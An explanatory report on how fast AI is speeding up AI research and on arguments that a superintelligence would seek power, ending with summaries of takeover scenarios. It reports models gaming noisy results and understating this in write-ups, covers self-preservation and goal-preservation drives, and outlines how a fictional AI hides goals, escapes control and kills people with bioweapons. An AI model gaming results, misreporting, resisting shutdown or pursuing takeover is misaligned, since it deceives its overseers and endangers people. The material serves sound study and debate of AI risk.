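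Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 542 categories. Claude then investigated how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels. Using Claude is a reasonable way to handle so many tasks, but it means Anthropic's own AI graded how much the company depends on it. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures.

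The forecasting company FutureSearch notes that, according to Google's documentation, its Gemini 4 Argon model has reached neither of Google's warning thresholds for AI research. One threshold is for automating the research and the other is for accelerating it.

### Why a share of the work is not a speed-up

Suppose a project takes people 100 days, and AI learns to do 80 days' worth of the work instantly. If people do the rest at the old pace, the project still takes 20 days, so it goes at most five times faster. Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. If AI does a share p of the work s times faster than people did, then:

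speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | AI is 3 times faster | AI is 10 times faster | AI is instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 2.1 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 99% | 2.9 | 9.2 | 100 |

The share here is measured by the time people used to need for the work. A company that automates 80% of its tasks may have automated far less than 80% of that time if the remaining tasks are the long ones.

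Anthropic's 26% would by itself allow a speed-up of at most 1.4 times, even if Claude did that share instantly. But Claude also helps with most of the other work. If it also halved the time people needed for another 64%, the work as a whole would go 2.4 times faster. If its help with that 64% saved no time, because people had to check and repair what it produced, the speed-up would still be at most 1.4 times. The published shares are compatible with both outcomes.

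In the table, raising the share of work automated from 80% to 90% lifts the ceiling on the speedup from 5 to 10, and raising it to 99% lifts the ceiling to 100. Research could therefore speed up modestly for years and then very sharply once AI took over the judgements that people still make. But the law can underestimate the speedup because it assumes that the mix of work stays the same. A company whose agents are excellent at running small experiments can run far more of them and rely less on the work the agents do badly.

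### How much faster is Anthropic?

The best outside evidence on the actual speed-up comes from the evaluation organisation METR. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks from August to October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

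The public part of the case rests on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that since October 2025 the company's score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the estimate fell to 1.4. The lower figure might mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains, or that its models are less tuned to the tests than its rivals'.

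According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR's staff were confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, and they tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI. On that estimate, AI alone would have raised the pace to roughly 1.8 times its old level. They found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year.

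Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" to keep it from competitors. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that the redactions included the analysis of bottlenecks. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement.) Still, METR took no payment, and its staff had not expected a large effect. Mowshowitz mentions that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

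METR's estimate is also better evidence than staff's own estimates of how much AI helps them. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that a staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse and people judge their own speed-up badly. Anthropic's engineers estimated a fourfold gain in their productivity. If both figures are roughly right, the difference is consistent with Amdahl's law, since faster engineers still have to wait for experiments and decisions.

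The uncertainty matters because Anthropic ties safety commitments to such numbers. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic said publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the company gave a central estimate just under two and considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

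### Can AI carry out a whole research project?

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI of whether AI can replace researchers rather than just speed them up. Epoch AI chose a recent human invention, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a training technique in which a model teaches itself from its own earlier mistakes. It then asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to invent a new technique that would beat a strong existing one. Each model had 3,000 hours of time on specialised chips and no internet access, and neither had seen the SDPO paper.

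Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but it also made training much slower. After Owen and Bye adjusted for the slowdown, the figure fell to 15%, and even that gain seemed to come from Sol copying older methods. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

Both models also overstated their results. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. In its working notes, Fable 5 described the repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol did not mention its own at all. A company using such agents would have to check every result, which would take up much of the time they saved.

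Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. They did better but still fell short of the original, so the models had trouble not only coming up with the idea but also making a known idea work. However, Epoch used only one invention, and matching a published breakthrough is a high standard that most human researchers would not meet in a given month either.

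*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI agent on research questions with no single score to improve. The questions came from two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and were central to those papers. The agent, running on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 of model use, further credit for experiments and full web access to produce a paper on each. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agent's papers as they would any submission.

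The agent did all the engineering without help, but both papers failed. Human reviewers confidently gave them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agent's initial ideas closely resembled those of the human authors, but it tested them on small or artificial datasets and presented the lack of a result as a finding. In both runs it dropped its most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course. Automated reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human reviewers later found, and the agent responded by adding caveats. It finished each run with more than half of the model budget unspent. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol went wrong in nearly all the same ways.

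Kirgis and colleagues concede that two papers are a very small sample and that the graders, who knew they were reading AI-written work, may have preferred their own approach. They chose this design because the usual alternative, submitting AI-written papers to conferences anonymously, is unreliable for other reasons. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same submissions, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would be rejected if reviewed again. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and announce only the successes.

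The models in both studies are no longer the newest, but newer ones still fall short. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models, including those two, tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

### Where AI has already improved AI

AI does much better when a computer can score each attempt. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which Novikov and colleagues presented in 2025, was an early example. A language model proposes changes to a program, a second program runs and scores each version, and the best versions become the starting point for the next round. AlphaEvolve made one of the core calculations in training Google's Gemini models 23% faster, which shortened the whole training by 1%. It also improved job scheduling in Google's data centres enough to recover 0.7% of the company's computing power. AlphaEvolve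 uses Gemini, so Gemini helped to speed up its own training, though by far too little to start a runaway process.

In January 2026 Yuksekgonul and colleagues used a method called TTT-Discover to rewrite chip-level code from AlphaFold, the protein-modelling AI. The result outperformed the best human version by more than 15%. Specialists who examined it found that its strategy was much like that of the best human engineers, but better executed. Kirgis and colleagues list several other successes from 2026, including agents that searched for faster ways to train a small language model and beat the human baseline. They also cite OpenAI's July announcement that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped to train a smaller model called Luna, saving researchers several weeks, but note that the release's 81-page safety document leaves this out.

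Some agents also rewrite their own scaffolds and keep the changes that raise their test scores. *Beneath the Surface* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) found that this can work without retraining, but that the gains are unreliable and expensive, and they often fail to carry over to other tasks.

The gap between the two kinds of work has become wide in mathematics. In 2026 AI systems solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, and a computer could check many of the proofs line by line. Yet Toby Ord, in an essay that Patel quotes, sees "very little evidence that they can ask powerful questions" or open up new fields.

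### How long a task can AI complete?

METR's best-known measurement is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes human experts. Researchers time the experts on a set of tasks, then see which of them the model can do, as *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) explains. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) lists horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 in 2022, 4 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in 2024, 6 hours for GPT-5.2 in 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. If the horizon kept doubling every 131 days, it would reach about 60 hours by December, or a week and a half of full-time human work. That is an extrapolation, and METR is finding progress harder to measure, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

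A 50% success rate is low for work that nobody checks. At an 80% success rate, METR put the time horizon of Opus 4.6 at 1 hour 10 minutes, a tenth of its horizon at 50%. The tasks also have clear instructions and a scorable result, whereas researchers spend much of their day deciding what to do and whether a surprising result is real.

OpenAI's figures suggest that this makes a large difference. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help. That is close to METR's success rate of one half, but on tasks of a few hours rather than twelve or more. The two sets of tasks differ in many ways, so the comparison is rough. Results also varied by type of task. The agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the software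 that runs finished models. OpenAI's "research intern" can do some tasks that take days, but it evidently can't reliably do tasks that take a few hours.

### When might AI do all of it?

In a 2023 survey described in Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, almost 3,000 AI researchers gave a 50% chance that AI could do every job better and more cheaply than people by 2047. Many forecasts have since moved to much earlier dates. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and almost fully automates it by the end of that year. The extrapolation assumes that the tasks people still do will be as easy to automate as the earlier ones were. The Epoch and Kirgis results give some reason to doubt this.

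Earlier in 2026 Patel was still among the doubters and would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. On 13 November he wrote that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030. METR's findings at Anthropic and the laboratories' own figures helped change his mind, but the progress in mathematics influenced him most.

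Patel accepts Ord's criticism but uses it to argue that persistence and a wide knowledge of neighbouring fields, which AI already has, would help more in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians want understanding, so a machine that proves theorems without suggesting new ideas doesn't give them much of what they want. AI companies mainly want to know which method trains a better model, and they have made enormous progress with little new theory. Patel cites an AI researcher's view that people could have invented the transformer two years earlier by combining ideas that were already available.

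This is a good reason to expect AI research to be easier to automate than most sciences. But the models did badly on Epoch's test even though it had the feature Patel relies on, a score that rises when a method works. Unlike a formal proof, which can be checked with certainty and little compute, a training method has to be tested in an expensive run, and the result is partly noise. That noise is how Sol and Fable 5 were able to inflate their scores. Patel himself has argued for the past year and a half that current models lack basic abilities to learn on the job, and still holds in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that this limits how useful they are.

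In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Patel reports that the researcher Ege Erdil sees about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. His opponent in the debate, Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, puts the same chance above 50% and expects superintelligence in 2027. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano falls between them, with a one-in-three chance of a superintelligence able to overthrow a government within a year if nobody slows down, according to *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

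Erdil gave two reasons for his view in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025). The first, which is still disputed, was that automated researchers would run short of computing power for experiments. The second was that AI lacked many abilities that people take for granted and would need much more computing power to acquire them. This second reason is now somewhat weaker, since AI has gained several of those abilities faster than he expected, and a 20% chance within about two years is already far from "multi-decade". Epoch plans to repeat its test as new models appear. If a model matched a human invention it had never seen, that would be strong evidence for the shorter forecasts.

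## Why would a superintelligence seek resources and power?

A superintelligence might seek resources and power because they would help it achieve almost any goal. Proponents of this argument say that its goals could differ from the ones its makers intended, and that agents with very different goals would pursue many of the same means. Critics mostly accept that power is useful, but they dispute whether an AI would take it from people.

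### Why its goals might differ from ours

An agent pursues its final goals for their own sake and its instrumental goals because they help it achieve something else. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) defended the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent's intelligence, meaning its skill at finding means to an end, does not determine its final goals. A chess program, for example, searches for the moves that lead to the highest score. If a programmer reverses the scoring, the program will use the same search to look for ways to lose.

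*Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid*, a summary of a philosophy paper in the journal *Ratio*, questions whether the rest of the argument relies on the same kind of intelligence as the orthogonality thesis. The thesis is most plausible for the narrower skill of finding ways to achieve a goal, while the claim that a superintelligence would escape human control seems to assume general intelligence, which would include the ability to ask whether a goal is worth pursuing. But an AI could examine its goals without changing them, because it would judge them by the values it already had. The narrower skill might also be enough to escape control.

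The thesis is modest because it leaves open which goals an AI would have. Those goals depend largely on training, which can go wrong even when developers know what they want.

Developers often reward something they can measure as a proxy for what they care about. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) describes an experiment in which an agent in a simulated garden earned more reward when it saw fewer dry tomatoes. The agent learned to put a bucket over its head and stopped watering the plants.

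Training can also give an agent a goal that generalises badly, as with the agent that kept going to the coin's old spot. Another agent learned to open chests with keys, but it also learned the goal of collecting keys. In a new environment with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests.

Thorstad doubts that such failures would become catastrophic in more capable AI. The agents that failed were very simple, whereas language models learn from text on nearly every area of human knowledge and understand a good deal about what people want. He tested this with an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a superintelligence is told to cure cancer quickly and gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would do this, the model refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

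The answer is good evidence that the model understood the problem, but weaker evidence of how an AI would act while pursuing a difficult goal. In Epoch AI's research test, Claude Fable 5 evidently understood that it was fishing for better results but carried on. This was minor misconduct, nothing like a bid for power. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites a review that found strong evidence of AI exploiting badly specified rewards and growing evidence of bad generalisation, but no clear example of fully intentional power-seeking. The suggested explanation is that AI was not yet sophisticated enough, which is possible but hard to test in advance.

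### Four things that almost any agent could use

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro presented the best-known early version of the argument at an AI conference in Memphis in March 2008. His example, in the transcript *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), was a robot whose only goal is to play chess. He argued that unless its designers were very careful, a sufficiently powerful chess robot would resist shutdown, break into other machines to copy itself and steal resources. He called these behaviors "drives", meaning tendencies that appear unless something specifically counteracts them, rather than urges like hunger.

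Bostrom generalized this into the thesis of instrumental convergence. Some things would make agents more likely to achieve their final goals, across many different goals and situations, so he expected many intelligent agents to pursue them. The four most relevant here are self-preservation, keeping their goals unchanged, self-improvement and acquiring resources.

Self-preservation helps with nearly any goal that an AI has yet to achieve. As Russell puts it, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. An AI could have this reason to survive without fearing death, and it may not matter which copy of it survives. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) argues that an AI would have reason to make copies of itself and spread them out, so that losing one mattered less. It would still usually try to preserve itself, because it could be more certain of its own commitment to the goal than of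 its copies' commitment.

An AI would also have reason to keep its present goals. Omohundro imagined someone changing an agent that loves books into one that burns them. The agent would try to prevent the change because it would be a disaster by its present standards. He allowed that an AI might change its goals in a few cases. It might have a strange goal about its own goals, or delete parts of its goals that took up memory and would never matter. It might also adopt a desire for revenge to make its threats credible.

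*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) rejects this part of the argument. It argues that instrumental rationality requires agents to take suitable means to the goals they have, so an agent that abandons a goal does not violate the requirement, because it no longer has that goal. However, an agent that plans would decide whether to abandon a goal while it still had it, and could foresee that doing so would make achieving the goal less likely. If it chose by its current goals, it would normally keep them.

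Self-improvement can benefit an AI for as long as it operates, since a better learning algorithm helps with every later task. Omohundro doubted that developers could prevent it just by forbidding it. An AI that expected to benefit from changing its own code would treat any barrier as a problem to solve, perhaps by building a second agent to make improvements it could not make itself. He also expected the AI to change itself cautiously, because a mistake might alter its goals. An AI that could not tell whether a more intelligent successor would share its goals would face much the same problem as its makers, and might delay building one.

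Space, time, energy and matter are useful for almost any goal. The chess robot could use more computing power to search for moves, and money to buy chess books and hire tutors. Nothing in its goal gives it a reason to care who loses these resources. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* explains how the need for resources can cause conflict even between compatible goals. Suppose one person wants everything to be red and another wants everything to be a cube. A world of red cubes would satisfy both, but they would compete for energy if there were too little to complete both projects.

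These drives also have exceptions. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible, and one that aims to be as unintelligent as possible.

Omohundro also assumed that a powerful AI would come to maximise a utility function, a consistent score for how desirable each outcome is. He argued that inconsistent preferences are expensive, because someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis could keep paying to travel in circles. A self-improving AI would want to remove such flaws before anyone exploited them. But an agent with consistent preferences need not be ambitious. It could consistently prefer a quiet life, or prefer to leave people alone. AI Impacts points out that economic pressure may favour AI that is "goal-directed" in some weaker sense, without any drive to control everything.

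### A theorem about keeping options open

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) set out to prove part of this argument mathematically. In a small example of the central idea, an agent can enter either a dead end, which leads to one outcome, or a hub, from which it can choose among three others. It cares only about which outcome it reaches. We don't know what it wants, so we give each of the four outcomes an independent random value from the same continuous distribution.

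The hub is the better choice unless the best outcome happens to be the one in the dead end. All four outcomes are equally likely to be the best, so:

P(hub is better) = 3/4

With n outcomes behind the hub, the probability that the agent chooses it is n/(n+1), which is about 91% for ten outcomes and 99% for a hundred. The agent usually chooses the hub because the outcome it wants is more likely to be there, not because it wants options for their own sake.

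The theorem does not require independent random values. Any four different values, such as 1, 2, 3 and 4, can be assigned to the outcomes in 24 ways. The highest value is in the dead end in 6 of these assignments and behind the hub in 18. Turner and colleagues proved that, in environments with the right symmetries, at least as many reassignments favour the position with more options as favour the one with fewer. They use "most" in this sense when they write that "most" goals favour keeping options open.

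They define the power of a position as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible goals:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average over R of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here s is the agent's current state, and the reward function R assigns a reward to each state. V* is the most reward the agent could collect from s onwards, with a reward t steps away counting for γ^t of its full value. The discount rate γ (gamma) is close to 1 for a patient agent and close to 0 for one that cares only about the next step. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent cannot change its current state, and the factor in front keeps the result finite for very patient agents. If rewards are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and the agent stays at whichever outcome it reaches, the dead end has a power of 1/2 and the hub has a power of 3/4.

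Shutdown usually leaves an agent with no further options. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with the video game *Pac-Man*. If a ghost catches the player, the game ends in a single final state, but a player who survives can still reach thousands of others. If a designer kept the maze and the ghosts but changed what the game rewards, a player who maximises the long-run average score would still avoid dying immediately under most scoring systems.

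### What the theorem assumes, and Turner's second thoughts

The proof assumes a finite world that the agent can observe completely and an agent that acts optimally, and real AI meets none of these conditions. It also gives every reassignment of rewards equal weight, although designers try to choose good rewards, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge. The proof concerns the agent's own options, not other people's. Turner and colleagues conjectured, but did not prove, that a patient agent would accumulate resources at others' expense, and they did not yet understand when seeking power would mean disempowering anyone else.

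In a 2022 sequel, Turner and a co-author removed several of these restrictions and found similar tendencies in agents that choose imperfectly or settle for a good enough result. They argued that the tendencies depend on the process that produces the agent being "retargetable", meaning that changing a setting such as the reward can direct it towards many different outcomes. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) cites another follow-up, which found that, under simplifying assumptions, power-seeking can remain likely in trained agents.

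Turner has nevertheless come to criticise how people apply this work to trained AI. A footnote in a later version warns that the paper treats the reward function as a reasonable description of the agent's goals. This is roughly true of some systems, such as a chess program rewarded only for winning, but not of others. Turner now argues that reward in modern training mainly controls how strongly each experience changes the network, so it can shape an AI's behaviour without becoming something the AI tries to maximise. He has written that he misdirected thousands of hours of his own work by confusing reward with an AI's goal.

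He also rejects the step from "most possible goals favour power" to "training will probably produce an AI that seeks power". Training does not pick a function at random, so counting the possibilities is a poor guide to the result. Almost all the functions that fit a network's training data perfectly give wrong answers to new questions, yet a network trained on 992 addition problems learned to add numbers it had not seen.

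Defenders of counting arguments reply that these arguments are a reasonable way to express ignorance. If you know nothing about Bob's taste in food and most restaurants in his town are Chinese, you should expect him to go to a Chinese restaurant. But developers know much more than that about an AI, because they choose its training and can test what it does. Turner still thinks the theorems are useful for understanding an AI that chooses actions by their effect on an outcome it cares about, such as the number of diamonds or paperclips. He also worries about people who deliberately turn AI systems into agents and give them large projects.

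### Does rationality alone lead to power?

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow examined which choices rationality favours if an agent's desires are random. He found a bias towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve the agent's desires and allow more choices later. He found no such bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list, and concluded that the biases he did find only weakly support the expectation of catastrophe. Drawing on Gallow, Thorstad adds that disempowering people might even reduce an AI's options by leaving it with fewer agents to interact with.

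Gallow's result depends on assuming very little about what the agent wants or what its world is like, but the case for acquiring resources depends on particular facts, such as that building anything takes energy and matter. These facts strengthen the case only for goals that require a lot of building or computing.

*Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* (Sharadin) argues that the instrumental convergence thesis also needs an account of what it means to promote a goal. For example, acquiring an extra million dollars may raise an AI's chance of success compared with doing nothing, but not compared with the best alternative use of its time. Sharadin considers two kinds of account and finds that neither supports a dangerous form of convergence.

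Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends a limited version of the claim that they will. He defines an agent as more powerful if it can choose from a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes. If one position offers every option that another does and more, an agent with unknown goals is more likely than not to choose it. If the position offers more in every direction, as extra money or computing power might, almost any agent will choose it and accept some risk to get it.

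Most real choices involve giving up some options to gain others, and Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank all such trade-offs in a way that predicts what an agent with unknown goals will do. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In position A, the agent can rule out one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. In position B, it can make one outcome three times as likely as each of the others. An agent that wants to avoid a single outcome is certain to do so in A but has a 92% chance in B. An agent that wants a single outcome has an 11% chance in A and a 25% chance in B. Which position is more useful therefore depends on what the agent wants.

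Power can also cost more than it is worth. In the hub example, suppose that the values of the outcomes are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that entering the hub costs a fixed amount c. The probability that the hub is still the better choice is then:

n/(n+1) − c + c^(n+1)/(n+1)

| Cost of entering the hub | 3 outcomes behind it | 10 outcomes | 100 outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 91% | 99% |
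| 0.1 | 65% | 81% | 89% |
| 0.25 | 50% | 66% | 74% |
| 0.5 | 27% | 41% | 49% |

The probability that an agent with unknown goals does better at the hub is always below 1 − c, however many outcomes the hub offers. Here c is the value the agent loses by choosing the hub, as a fraction of the full range of values. If c is one half, the agent will more often do better in the dead end.

Tarsney therefore thinks the usefulness of power may not help much in predicting how AI would behave in a world like today's, where even the most powerful people have nothing close to total control and seeking power is risky. But an agent with near-absolute power could bring about almost any outcome and get nearly anything it wanted. Most agents would find this tempting unless they already expected to do very well or the downsides were very large. So the argument is much stronger for one AI far ahead of everyone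 else than for an AI with many capable rivals.

### Useful to have, but would it act?

*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) criticises the formal results, and Thorstad developed the criticism in his 2026 paper. His main point is that an agent may not pursue everything that would be useful to it. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Showing that power would help many agents therefore does not show that they would pursue it. A catastrophe further requires that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently.

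He also criticises how the theorem counts options. Suppose designers replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a huge network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most goals favour going there, so developers could avoid the danger by making Dreamland available to the AI. A sophisticated agent would more plausibly regard all those states as much the same and treat them as one, in which case the number of states is a poor guide to whether it would avoid shutdown.

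Thorstad's deeper objection is that values do not come from random reassignment. He argues that his preference for helping an old lady across the street is not a matter of luck, even though there are more ways to harm her than to help her. He thinks an imperfectly trained superintelligence could still learn that shutting itself down would be better than disempowering humanity.

These objections seriously weaken the theorem as a prediction about real AI, but they do less damage to Omohundro's argument, which does not rely on counting goals. More computing power would help a chess robot no matter how many other goals are possible. Nor would a catastrophe require most AI systems to seek control. Tarsney notes that a 50% chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough to worry about. Thorstad's own scruples offer little reassurance about AI, because he acquired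 them through a human upbringing. Alignment research has not yet settled whether training can reliably produce similar scruples in a superintelligence.

### LeCun's objection

Yann LeCun, a neural network pioneer who was then Facebook's chief AI scientist, argued in 2019 that people who fear AI are projecting human nature onto machines. In a *Scientific American* article, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador wrote that humans have a survival instinct because they evolved. AI did not evolve, they argued, so it would have no drive to survive or dominate unless someone built one in.

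The argument for instrumental convergence does not need a survival instinct, and LeCun is right that intelligence does not bring one with it. The chess robot avoids shutdown only because it cannot play chess afterwards. Turner and colleagues cite LeCun and Zador's article and respond that the tendency in their own model comes from the structure of the environment rather than from human-like instincts.

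LeCun had a better reply in an online debate with Russell the same year, arguing that a robot sent to fetch coffee has no reason to preserve itself once it has delivered the coffee. He also thought engineers would have to be very foolish to give a powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards. Limited goals do reduce the danger. But companies increasingly want agents that can work on large projects for days, and developers also have to specify and train the safeguards, which can go wrong in the same ways as any other goal. Language models also learn from human writing, which is full of characters who want to stay alive, so developers might build in something like a survival instinct without meaning to.

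### When would an AI take resources from people?

An AI that found resources useful could still buy them, share them or do without them. It would take them from people only if several other conditions were also met.

A superintelligence would seek resources and power only if it wanted more than it could get peacefully. Booking a flight takes very little, but an AI trying to produce as much of something as possible would never have enough. The two cases are not always easy to separate, because an AI could keep using computing power to become slightly more certain that it had booked the right flight. Each further check would bring a smaller benefit, though, so even a small penalty for checking could make it stop.

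For a superintelligence's pursuit of power to threaten people, its gain would also have to be their loss. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, all so willing to defer to one another that any of them could decide the toppings. Each has complete power over the order without depriving anyone else of it. Power becomes a source of conflict when agents want different things and refuse to give way. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* suggests that an AI able to operate independently in space might prefer to cooperate with people on Earth while it built up its abilities. But as it did so, it would gradually stop depending on infrastructure that people control, so its reason to cooperate might not last.

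The AI would also have to place too little weight on what happened to people. Thorstad describes two ways it could do so. It might barely care whether humanity lost control of its future, or it might care a good deal but value something else so highly that an achievable amount of that thing would outweigh the harm.

Finally, the AI would have to expect conflict to go better for it than cooperation. Suppose it values complete control at 1 and a failed attempt, after which people shut it down, at 0. If v is the value of continued cooperation and p is the chance that a takeover succeeds, it does better by attempting one only if:

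p > v

An AI that could get 95% of what it wanted by cooperating would need more than a 95% chance of success to gain on average from trying to seize power. An AI that wanted to fill the universe with paperclips, and valued each one equally, might get less than a millionth of what it wanted by cooperating. It would then gain on average from an attempt with a one-in-a-million chance of success, unless waiting would give it a better chance. In this argument, open-ended goals are so dangerous because they make even a very risky conflict look worthwhile.

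People can influence both sides of the inequality. Better security lowers p, and arrangements that let an AI achieve harmless goals raise v. But p could rise as the AI becomes more capable or as people give it control of more systems. An AI that cooperated only because it expected to lose might then turn against people, as in Bostrom's "treacherous turn".

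## How might an AI gain money, computing power and influence?

An AI could earn resources by doing useful work, steal them, or receive them from people who trust it. Written scenarios of a takeover combine these routes in different ways. They give critics a specific sequence of events to check, rather than a general worry. They can also mislead, because added detail makes a story more vivid but less likely to happen exactly as told.

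### Four stories of a takeover

Chapter 6 of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, as summarised in the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 8*, describes an AI takeover in four phases. First, researchers build a "seed AI" that increasingly helps to improve itself. It then does most of that work alone, and an intelligence explosion follows. In the third phase, it secretly makes a long-term plan while pretending to cooperate, and escapes human control if it needs to. Finally, it acts openly, perhaps killing people at the start to remove opposition.

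Bostrom listed six "superpowers" that an AI could use to gain money, computing power and influence: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and making money. An ability counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined ability of the rest of civilisation. The AI would not need all six at the start, since one that excelled at AI research could build the social skills it lacked. In Bostrom's account, the AI gains most of its resources after it has become superintelligent, so it hardly matters whether people would be willing to provide them.

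Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares tell a different story in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). A fictional company, Galvanic, runs its new model, Sable, overnight on an enormous number of chips to work on famous mathematical problems. Sable works out that it wants things its makers do not, and hides this. Copies of it later run on computers that Galvanic doesn't control. It steals and earns money, and people work for it, many without knowing who employs them. Sable is not yet superintelligent and still needs people to run power stations and factories. It causes a pandemic that leaves the survivors dependent on AI for medical treatment and labour, so they build more computers and robots for it. It later becomes superintelligent and no longer needs people.

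*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed timetable. By September 2027, a fictional American company called OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4, an AI that is better than any person at AI research and thinks roughly 50 times faster. Agent-4's goals are to continue its research, gain influence and avoid shutdown. Researchers find signs that it is working against them, and a whistleblower tells the press. A committee of company and government representatives must then decide whether to keep using Agent-4 while a Chinese rival is only two months behind.

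In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue.

| Date in the story | What the AI gains | Who provides it |
|---|---|---|
| November 2027 | Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, to serve its interests, and Agent-5 wins more autonomy | The committee, which wants to beat China |
| December 2027 | A role as trusted adviser | Members of Congress, senior officials and generals |
| Mid-2028 | Almost complete control of OpenBrain's computers, and release to the public | The company |
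| Late 2028 | Factories that make a million robots a month, and a growing military role | Investors and the US government |
| 2029 | A merger with its Chinese counterpart, disguised as a peace treaty | Both governments |
| Mid-2030 | Sole control, after it kills almost everyone with biological weapons | Nobody |

In a scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, an AI called Agent-5 could attempt a coup in December 2027, but people could probably still switch it off, so it works through ordinary politics instead. They write that that month was probably "the last month in which humans had any plausible chance" of controlling their future.

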